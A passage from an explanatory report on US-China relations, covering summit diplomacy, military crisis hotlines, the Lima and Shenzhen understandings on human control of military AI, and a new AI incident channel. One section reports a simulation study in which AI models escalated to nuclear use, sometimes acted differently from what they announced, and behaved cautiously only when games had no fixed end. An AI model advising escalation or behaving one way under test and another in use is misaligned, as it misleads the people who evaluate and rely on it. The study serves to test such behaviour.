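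Trump also values prestige. He called Xi's airport greeting "a big win" before their talks began, and he has praised the pomp of earlier meetings similarly. Xi can therefore offer him prestige in return without conceding much. This gives both presidents a personal stake in the relationship looking good, and so some reason to call each other before retaliating. But both can also be satisfied with a summit even if their officials have finished nothing.

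Ceremony takes little effort and is probably worthwhile as a way to keep the two leaders in contact, but it is a poor way to obtain anything specific unless the two sides agree on the exchange in advance. Washington has most to gain by asking for concessions before it issues an invitation, because withdrawing a publicly promised honour would be a slight that makes it harder for China to concede.

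## Have crisis lines between the two militaries worked?

The crisis lines have seldom worked in the first hours of a crisis, when they would help most. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have refused American calls or left them unanswered, and Beijing has cut off military talks to punish Washington over Taiwan. Calls arranged in advance have gone better, and two may have eased fears of an attack in 2020 and 2021.

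### What the links are for

A crisis line is a standing phone or message link for urgent contact. The two militaries have few of these, and most of their arrangements with each other are regular meetings or sets of rules.

| Link | Began | Purpose | Use in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air | None, except for reviewing an accident later |
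| Defence telephone link | 2008 | Secure calls between the two defence ministries | Depends on the other side agreeing to a call |
| Memorandum on notification | 2014 | Each side tells the other about major military activities, voluntarily | Little |
| Memorandum on air and maritime encounters | 2014 | Rules for crews whose ships or aircraft meet | Crews can speak by radio |
| Crisis communications working group | 2020 | Officials plan how to communicate in a crisis | None |
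| Talks between theatre commanders | 2024 (first call) | The US commander in the Pacific speaks to Chinese regional commanders | Possible, but little tried |

The 1998 agreement followed a 1994 incident in the Yellow Sea, when an American carrier group tracked a Chinese submarine and China sent up fighters. Barack Obama and Xi announced the two memoranda at their Beijing summit in November 2014. Under the encounter rules, crews should keep a safe distance, report their actions by radio and avoid simulating attacks. In 2015 the two militaries added rules for air encounters and a procedure for using the telephone link in a crisis. None of this is legally binding.

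### The EP-3 collision, April 2001

On 1 April 2001, two Chinese fighters were following a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane with 24 people aboard over the South China Sea, about 110 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. By China's account, one of the fighters and the EP-3 collided at 9:07 a.m. local time. The fighter crashed, killing its pilot, Wang Wei. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan, at 9:33.

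During those 26 minutes the American crew broadcast distress calls and heard no answer. China said it had received no request to land. Staff at the US embassy in Beijing then spent much of the day calling Chinese officials who did not pick up. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally. He still did not get a meeting until that evening, about 12 hours after the landing, when he saw an assistant foreign minister.

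President George W. Bush publicly demanded access to the crew on 2 April. American diplomats first saw them late on 3 April, about two and a half days after they landed. Jiang Zemin, China's president, left the next day for a tour of Latin America. The crew flew home on 12 April, after Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing without clearance.

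The defence telephone link did not exist yet. The presidents had a direct line, which their governments had agreed on in 1998, but Bush and Jiang did not speak during the crisis. Officers did not hold a special meeting under the maritime agreement to discuss the collision until September.

A quicker answer might not have helped much, because Chinese leaders seem to have had poor information. James Mulvenon, an American specialist on the PLA, argued that officers on Hainan told Beijing that the American plane had caused the collision by turning suddenly into the fighter. The leadership had no independent way to check this account. If Chinese leaders had taken a call at 10 a.m., they might have only given Washington the same account sooner and committed themselves to it.

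### The balloon, February 2023

The balloon crisis developed over a week, which gave the two governments far more time. The Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023, crossed Canada and reached Idaho on 31 January. On 1 February it was over Montana, where the US Air Force keeps nuclear missiles, and that evening the State Department called in a senior Chinese diplomat. The Pentagon told the public the next day.

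On 3 February Beijing expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship blown off course. Secretary of State Antony Blinken spoke to Wang Yi by phone and postponed a trip to China. On 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Lloyd Austin, the defence secretary, immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but Beijing declined. Five days later China's defence ministry said the shootdown had not created a "proper atmosphere" for talks between the militaries.

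Diplomats had been talking for three days when China's defence ministry refused Austin's call, so the two governments were never out of contact, whereas they had almost no contact on the first day of the 2001 crisis. Austin also asked for the call only after the missile had hit the balloon, when he could explain what the United States had done but the Chinese could no longer influence it. Washington had known about the balloon for a week, and a military call on 1 February would have been a fairer test of the line.

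### Two calls that got through

On 30 October 2020, four days before the US presidential election, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called General Li Zuocheng, chief of China's joint staff. Milley later told the Senate that intelligence had convinced him the Chinese feared an American attack. He said he knew Trump had no such intention and that he wanted to tell Li so. He called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

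No clash followed, but most of the evidence that there was a danger to avert comes from Milley's own testimony. Theorists of signalling distrust assurances like his, which are as easy to give when false as when true, but Li had spoken to him before and could watch whether American forces moved. When the calls became public, Trump accused Milley of treason, which might make a later chairman more hesitant to make such calls.

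### Why Beijing does not answer

The most charitable explanation is that Chinese officers are not allowed to speak until the top leadership has decided what to say. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The defence minister, who is the American defence secretary's counterpart, mainly handles relations with foreign militaries and commands no troops or ships. Wei had even less authority than usual in February 2023, because he had left the commission the previous October and was about to retire.

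The PLA's own criticism of its officers supports the same conclusion. Its newspapers use the slogan "five incapables" to criticize commanders who cannot, among other things, judge a situation or understand their superiors' intentions. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *ASD Ratner and DASD Chase Discussion on the CMPR at CSIS* (2024), Michael Chase, then the Pentagon's top official for China, emphasized their trouble managing unexpected situations. The problem still concerns the US Army, whose war college devoted a conference in March 2026 to how well the PLA reacts to crises, according to the Strategic Studies Institute's *2026 Carlisle Conference on the PLA* (2026).

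Chinese officials more often argue that crisis lines would encourage the United States to take risks. Some have told Americans that a crisis line is like a seat belt for a driver who is speeding. Li Shangfu, who succeeded Wei, made the same point at a conference in Singapore in June 2023. He said the way to prevent incidents was for foreign warships and planes to stay away from China, and added, "mind your own business". The argument makes sense, because a government that wants American surveillance flights to stop has little reason to make them safer. But the United States flew these missions before the telephone link existed and continued them after China suspended talks in 2022, so withholding contact does not seem to have discouraged them.

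Others think Beijing uses silence as leverage. In their view, Beijing knows that Washington values military contact more than Beijing does, so it can withdraw contact as punishment and demand concessions for restoring it. During 2023, Chinese officials linked a meeting with Li to the sanctions Washington had imposed on him in 2018 over purchases of Russian weapons.

The timing of each silence helps to distinguish these explanations. If officers are waiting for instructions, they should go quiet at first and answer once the leaders have decided. That fits the EP-3 collision well. If Beijing is using silence as leverage, it should refuse openly, give a political reason and persist for months, as it did after August 2022. The refusal over the balloon could fit either explanation. The public reason was political, but Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was, and if so, the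 military may also have been unable to explain it. Better equipment would not solve either problem. Giving duty officers permission to answer might help if they are waiting for instructions, but only Xi could decide to stop using silence as leverage.

### How Washington and Moscow did it

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. The Watch, a magazine of US Northern Command, traces it to the Cuban missile crisis the year before, when one of Khrushchev's most important letters to Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to be delivered and translated.

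The hotline was a teleprinter, which gave each side time to think before replying and to translate accurately. It linked the two leaderships directly, without going through defence ministers. Operators staffed it day and night and tested it constantly, so a message always reached someone whose job was to deliver it.

The US-Soviet hotline had its first serious use during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. American carrier aircraft took off towards the ship, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet commanders nearby would not take them for an attack on Egypt. This is the clearest case of a crisis line preventing a possible miscalculation. Leaders can also use a hotline to apply pressure.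 On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance.

The US and Chinese presidents have had a direct line for most of three decades, and equipment has never been the main obstacle to using it. After the Belgrade embassy bombing of May 1999, Bill Clinton tried to phone Jiang Zemin to apologise, and Jiang did not take the call for about a week. Soviet leaders answered their hotline with Washington because they had just been through the Cuban missile crisis, which could have destroyed their country. China and the United States have had no crisis that dangerous, and Chinese leaders may still see refusing a call as a safe way to express anger.

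### How leaders cut contact and restored it

On 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled talks between theatre commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the meetings under the maritime agreement. It also suspended cooperation on drugs and climate. It did not formally abolish the telephone link, but American officials said that calls to senior Chinese officers went unanswered while the PLA fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan. Austin, the US defence secretary, met Wei, his Chinese counterpart, in Cambodia that November, a week after Biden and Xi talked in Bali, but relations worsened again after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in early 2023.

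Blinken asked Beijing to restore the military channels when he visited in June 2023 and came away without them. Xi agreed five months later, at Woodside. What followed shows how long a presidential instruction can take to carry out:

- The two countries' top officers spoke by video on 21 December 2023.
- Defence policy talks resumed in January 2024 and maritime talks in April.
- Austin spoke to the new defence minister, Dong Jun, in April and met him in May.
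- The US commander in the Pacific did not hold his first call with a Chinese theatre commander until September 2024, ten months after Woodside.

Two months after that call, Dong declined to meet Austin at a gathering in Laos, and Beijing blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) called it the first breakdown in a year. Other contacts continued this time, so the refusal was a much smaller punishment than the one in 2022.

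### Did encounters become safer?

The Pentagon counted more than 180 "coercive and risky" Chinese intercepts of US aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. In one intercept in October 2023, a Chinese fighter flew within about three metres of an American bomber at night.

The published total cannot show whether the suspension of August 2022 caused this surge, because the count begins almost a year earlier, when the channels were open, and does not separate the months before and after the suspension. It shows at most that regular talks did not prevent a sharp rise.

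The evidence after Woodside is more encouraging. In December 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, then the US commander in the Pacific, told reporters that risky intercepts seemed to have stopped since the summit. They had previously averaged about 7.5 a month. If the incidents were independent, a month without one would happen by chance less than once in a thousand months. They probably were not independent, since they tend to come in bursts, but the change still looks real. American officials said the decline continued in 2024 but gave no comparable count, and there seems to be no such count for 2025 or 2026.

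But the crisis lines cannot explain the improvement, because Aquilino reported it three days before the two top officers held their first call and months before the maritime talks resumed. It seems much more likely that Xi, or someone acting for him, told Chinese pilots around the time of the summit to keep their distance from Americans. The improvement is therefore good evidence for leader-level talks but only weak evidence for the channels they restored. The restraint also seems to have been selective, since in May 2024 a Chinese fighter released flares in the path of an Australian naval helicopter over the Yellow Sea.

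### The agreement of September 2026

Military contact grew under Trump. Two days after the Busan summit, his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he and Dong had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", The Watch reported. The two militaries held maritime talks later that month (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army*, 2025). In December Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said again that the United States supported a wider range of contacts (U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks*).

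By the summer of 2026, Smith was calling the military relationship "stronger than it has been in years", though he was speaking at a Chinese embassy party for the PLA's 99th anniversary, where criticism would have been out of place. He also said that Washington wanted communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics" (Smith, in *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*), a promise that Beijing has never made.

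At the Washington summit in September, the two sides agreed that their militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". This memorandum is separate from the AI incident channel. China Military Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the commitment after the eight numbered results. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), said the Chinese statement gave few details.

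The crisis communications working group met fairly soon afterwards, in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon principal director, and Wang Wei, a Chinese senior colonel, led the delegations. Wang can draft a procedure but cannot promise that Xi's commanders will follow it. The Pentagon calls the meeting annual, but the group began in 2020 and China's defence ministry counted this as only its fourth meeting. The ministry's spokesman neither confirmed nor denied that Hegseth and the US commander in the Pacific might soon visit China.

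Progress on the memorandum itself has been slower. In mid-November the Russian magazine Profile, citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the two sides were trying to reach agreement before the Shenzhen summit but that disputes inside the US administration were holding them up. If that is right, the delay came from Washington, although Beijing has usually been the more reluctant side. Trump and Xi met on 19 November but did not announce that the memorandum had been signed.

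Naval officers met in Shanghai that same week, after an earlier meeting in Hawaii in May. China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that they reviewed a year of encounters under the 2014 rules, but gives no figures for how often crews had broken them. The most useful new contact may have been in Canada, at a regional conference of defence chiefs. General Yang Zhibin, who heads the command that would lead any Chinese operation against Taiwan, attended. His delegation held talks there with Americans, among others, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

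These contacts concern ships and aircraft far more than the weapons that could do the most damage. Ely Ratner, the Pentagon's senior official for Asia under Biden, said in December 2024 that China had explicitly refused to discuss its nuclear build-up, and that talks on space and cyber risks also fell well short of what was needed. Neither government has said that the new memorandum will cover these subjects, or whether it will require anyone to answer within a set time. Such a requirement would do more than another phone line to prevent a repeat of 2001 or 2023.

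## What have the leaders agreed about AI in nuclear and military decisions?

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that people should be involved in other military decisions too. Both governments published the Lima statement, but no known Chinese text confirms the Shenzhen understanding. The two agreements are not legally binding, and neither government has described a way to check the other's compliance.

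### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for about 90 minutes on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. WUTC's *Biden and Xi take a first step* (2024) reported that this was the first time China had made such a statement.

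Officials had settled the wording beforehand, and it seems to have taken them at least a year. Before the Woodside summit of 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the presidents were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command and autonomous weapons, but neither government's readout included such a pledge. Sullivan told reporters in Lima, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside", according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

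In September 2024, China had declined to endorse a document on military AI from an international conference in Seoul, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked what had changed, Sullivan said he could not speak for Beijing. China may have agreed to the Lima statement partly because it is narrower. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Seoul document covered every action critical to "informing and executing" that decision. Beijing may also have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president.

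Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and called the statement a basic principle to build on. The longer-term danger, he said, was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in this field. He had no assurance that Trump would honour the statement.

Before a leader decides whether to use a nuclear weapon, satellites and radars detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, planners match weapons to targets, and officers present options. AI could do all of that work without breaching the Lima statement. The statement also leaves out conventional strikes, although these could start a nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, so if an AI system picked a DF-26 launcher for a conventional strike, the strike might destroy part of China's nuclear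 force.

### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

Bessent described the newer understanding in an interview with CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him in three places:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI is the administration's term for AI
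- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Each version would bind the two militaries differently. The one about "any military decisions" covers the most decisions but requires only that a person be involved. The ban on autonomy is stricter but applies only to major actions. The last version would require a person to take part in launching an operation but would let AI run it from there. Bessent was speaking off the cuff and may not have intended these differences. But a military planner would need to know which version the presidents agreed to, and neither government has published one.

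The lines on AI in Xinhua's readout of the meeting do not mention weapons, armed forces or autonomy, so the readout does not settle the matter. Xi's general call for human control only repeats what he had said in Washington.

Bessent also had a reason to play up what the presidents had said. He listed the understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip but gave no specific results from the trade discussion. He leads the American side of the AI talks, but as Treasury secretary he has no authority over weapons. However, Beijing does not seem to have contradicted him, and inventing the exchange would have risked an embarrassing denial. Most likely, the presidents discussed the principle and their officials have not written it down. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how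 it would work.

### Three test cases

The gaps are easier to see when the terms are applied to particular weapons and decisions.

| Case | Lima statement | Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends a nuclear launch and a president approves it | Allows it | Allows it |
| An officer releases a drone swarm, which then picks its own targets | Does not apply | Unclear: depends on whether releasing the swarm counts as involvement in each attack |
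| Software answers a cyberattack by disabling foreign computers | Does not apply | Unclear: depends on who runs the software and how much damage counts as "major" |

If an AI system reported incoming missiles and recommended a launch, and the president agreed four minutes later, a human would have made the decision and neither promise would be broken, even though the machine supplied the facts, the options and the advice. "Control" could mean only that the president gives final approval. In a fuller sense, it would also require that he have information from another source, enough time to consider it and a real possibility of saying no.

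With the drone swarm, it is hard to say what counts as a decision. If every choice of target counts, an officer must take part in each one. An officer supervising 100 drones that each find a target within five minutes would have three seconds per target, hardly enough to look at a picture. If only the release of the swarm counts, the officer's involvement ends before the drones have found anything to attack. The word "major" does not help much either, because the same software could attack a truck, which is minor, or an aircraft carrier, which is surely major.

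The cyber response fits the terms worst because its whole purpose is speed. In 2014 Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, told *Wired* about a US programme called MonsterMind that would detect cyberattacks and could strike back automatically. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through computers in innocent countries, which the programme might hit. A government could argue that people were involved because they wrote the rules and switched the system on. It could also argue that the response was not a military decision, since civilian intelligence agencies do much of the hacking in both countries. Nobody can be sure in advance that disabling a server will do little harm, because a hospital may depend on it.

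Definitions could close some of these gaps. The governments could agree, for instance, that a person must approve any attack on the other side's territory or any cyber operation against its nuclear command. They would then have to define each term, which is probably why leaders prefer general wording.

### False alarms, short deadlines and trusted machines

People have caught dangerous errors made by warning systems before. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would involve far more missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket exhaust.

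How much an officer should trust an alarm depends on what else is happening. Suppose a system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of a nuclear attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real. In a crisis that raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, the same alarm has a 50% chance of being real. If AI then cuts false alarms to a tenth of their former rate, an alarm during the crisis has about a 91% chance of being real. That improvement is a good argument for using AI in early warning, but it also makes the remaining false alarms far more convincing. The false-alarm rate will also be partly a guess, because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test the system on.

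Leaders would have very little time to question the system. A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between continents, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive in half that time or less. Reagan complained in his memoir of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. China's leaders may come to face the same time pressure. According to the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, China's satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. The report described this as part of a capability to launch a counterstrike before the first enemy warhead lands. A country that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to decide whether an alarm is false, a decision it could avoid by waiting to be hit before retaliating.

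AI could give a leader more time to decide by sorting sensor data faster than analysts can, or less time if each side expects the other to act at machine speed.

People under such pressure tend to accept a machine's advice. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and its operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The operators were fully "involved" in Bessent's sense. An experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, published in 2024, tested this tendency on 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with help from a human or an AI adviser. People with a little knowledge of AI were the most likely to over-rely on it, while those who knew more were more careful. This suggests training would help, but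 the participants were members of the public looking at pictures at home, so the results are weak evidence of how trained officers would behave in a nuclear alert.

### What AI models do in simulated crises

Researchers have also examined the advice that AI models might give. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

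In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose to surrender or make a substantial concession. All-out nuclear war was rare, and some of it was accidental, because the simulation sometimes replaced a model's move with a more severe one to imitate the confusion of war.

Deadlines greatly changed the results. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end and won none of them. In games with a known final turn, it escalated sharply and won three-quarters of the time. An official who had tested it only in open-ended games would have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

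The study is more a warning about testing than a forecast of nuclear war. It covered only 21 games, the models had nothing real to lose when they lost a simulated city, and companies have since replaced all three models with newer ones. The simulation also rewarded winning, and models that play to win may treat nuclear weapons as one more option, even though human leaders have avoided using them since 1945.

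Different models also give different advice. For a 2025 benchmark of foreign policy decisions, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at CSIS tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some, including the Chinese model Qwen2 72B and the American model Llama 3.1 8B, recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also tended to recommend less forceful actions when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. The models date from 2024, so their exact rankings no longer matter much. But if two governments take advice from systems with different biases, each may misjudge how the other will react, even if a person approves every step.

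### Each country's own rules

American policy on nuclear weapons is broader than the agreement Biden obtained in Lima. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of nuclear policy, his administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2024 Congress stated as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision. American commanders still want to use AI in the nuclear system. General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of US nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make the decisions.

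The rules for other weapons are looser. The 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so the United States could build the drone swarm described above if it passed a senior review. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Anthropic refused. A Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want weapons that operated "without human involvement", but it would not let a supplier set the limit.

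China's oldest nuclear promise is never to use nuclear weapons first. This makes a hasty launch less likely, unless Chinese leaders mistake a false alarm for a first strike. China also told a United Nations forum in 2018 and 2022 that it opposed "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon must meet five criteria to fit China's definition, including that it is lethal, that no human controls it at any point in its task, and that nobody can stop it once it starts. A swarm that its operators could recall would therefore not count as unacceptable.

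China and the United States have therefore both kept the option of building weapons that choose their own targets. In February 2026, both also declined to endorse principles on military AI that 35 countries backed at a conference in A Coruña, Spain. If Bessent's broadest description of the Shenzhen understanding is accurate, the understanding goes further than either country's existing policy. It seems more likely that each government thinks its current rules already comply.

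### Why nobody can check

Human control over weapons is harder to verify than missile numbers because it has no comparable physical sign. Inspectors can count missiles, and New START, a US-Russian treaty, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, with satellites monitoring the silos between visits. But a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn one into the other after the inspectors had left.

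Inspecting the software would not solve this. A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, and even its developers cannot reliably predict from them how it will behave in every situation. Neither country would let a rival inspect its nuclear command software anyway, because the inspector might learn how to disable it. The promise also partly covers human judgment, and the record would be the same whether an officer thought carefully before pressing a button or pressed it automatically.

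In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth suggested limits on weapon features that outsiders can observe, such as physical characteristics or behaviour. For example, governments could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft. This would be easier to monitor than a promise about who makes a decision, but it would not cover the use of AI in early warning or launch advice.

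Supporters of the Lima statement think it is useful even without inspections. An officer or lawyer who opposes an automated launch system can cite the president's promise. Later negotiators can start from an agreed principle, as Sullivan hoped. Leaders also have personal reasons to keep the promise. Few would want a machine to take over their most important power, and Xi has spent years tightening his personal command of the PLA.

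Critics reply that a promise reveals nothing about a government's intentions if keeping it requires no change in behaviour. By Sullivan's own account, neither side was about to do what it renounced, so a government that planned to use AI recklessly elsewhere could have made the same promise just as easily. Harding's advice to doubt any guardrail that Washington cannot verify also applies here. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, in 1972 and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme.

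The comparison with biological weapons is a little harsh, because Moscow expected a military advantage from cheating. A government gains less from letting a machine launch its missiles, unless it fears that an enemy could kill its leaders in a surprise attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s so that it could still retaliate if its leaders were dead. The designers considered making Perimeter fully automatic, but they kept a few officers in a bunker to make the final decision.

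Beijing's earlier reluctance also suggests that the Lima statement had some value. If Beijing had seen no downside to the promise, it could have made it at Woodside. It may have been holding the concession back for a better moment, but that would still mean it thought the Americans wanted it. The statement is weak evidence of China's intentions. It is more useful as a standard that each government can hold the other to if one of them ever announces a system that plainly breaks it.

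### The declaration with Russia

Trump, Xi and Putin issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In its fourth point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xinhua published the full text as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), and the White House published the declaration as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), so this commitment does not rest on one side's account. The text does not mention AI, so it does not extend the Lima promise on human control to Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals.

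Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in Geneva in 1985, and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council repeated it on 3 January 2022. Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. Croucher also noted that New START had expired in February 2026, leaving American and Russian arsenals without limits, and that China's arsenal had grown to more than 600 warheads.

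The promised dialogue could matter more, because China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that the leaders gave no time frame and made no arms-control commitments. Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the line on nuclear war but told the reporters, "We need much more than rhetoric."

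Beijing added little about the summit at a briefing four days later. Asked whether the three leaders had discussed Ukraine, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China had released information on the summit and restated its position on the war (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 23, 2026*). If the dialogue begins, it would be a natural place to discuss AI in early warning, which the Lima statement left out. Each of the three governments would want to know how much the other two rely on AI to detect an attack.

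## What is the new AI dialogue, and how would its incident channel work?

The AI dialogue is a series of official talks on the risks and benefits of AI, led by the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice premier. The incident channel is meant to let either government warn the other when an AI system does something dangerous. Both governments announced the dialogue and the channel in September 2026, in only a few sentences. They do not seem to have published any procedure for sending or answering an alert.

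### How the dialogue began

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments should talk about AI. By July, Asia Times had reported that the talks would first cover the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property, and Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*, had also listed the risks of open-source models. When the governments announced the dialogue in September, neither mentioned intellectual property or open-source models.

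The delegations that met in New York on 20 September had come mainly to discuss trade. Xinhua's report on the meeting, carried by China Daily, had one sentence on AI. Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said follow-up work would continue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) adds that He Lifeng and Bessent led the session. The ministry did not count the 2024 Geneva talks, perhaps because it regards this as a new dialogue.

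Diplomats and national security staff ran the Geneva talks. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither that channel nor the State Department post behind it survived the change of administration. He Lifeng and Bessent are more senior and already meet regularly, which should make their dialogue less likely to lapse. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt it, and neither man's office runs his country's cyber defences.

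Bessent said on American television the next day that the two sides had agreed on a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents, according to Phoenix's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that he wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in November.

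### Two versions of one agreement

The summit produced a formal AI agreement, which the White House included in a fact sheet released late that Friday night. China's State Council published its own version on Saturday. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. At first the summit had seemed to produce no formal AI agreement, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, described it as ending without one.

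| Point | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
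| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. The most visible difference is the name for the technology. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text does not use the term, and in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later, only Trump uses it.

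The term "super intelligence" is mostly branding here, but researchers usually reserve it for systems far more capable than people. An official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the channel does not cover an ordinary AI agent because it is not a super intelligence. A one-sentence definition of the term would prevent that argument.

Both texts leave out important details about how the channel would work. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

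### Did the November exchange take place?

In October the two governments competed to set the AI agenda. According to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026), they were also discussing whether to make AI cooperation a planned outcome of the Shenzhen meeting.

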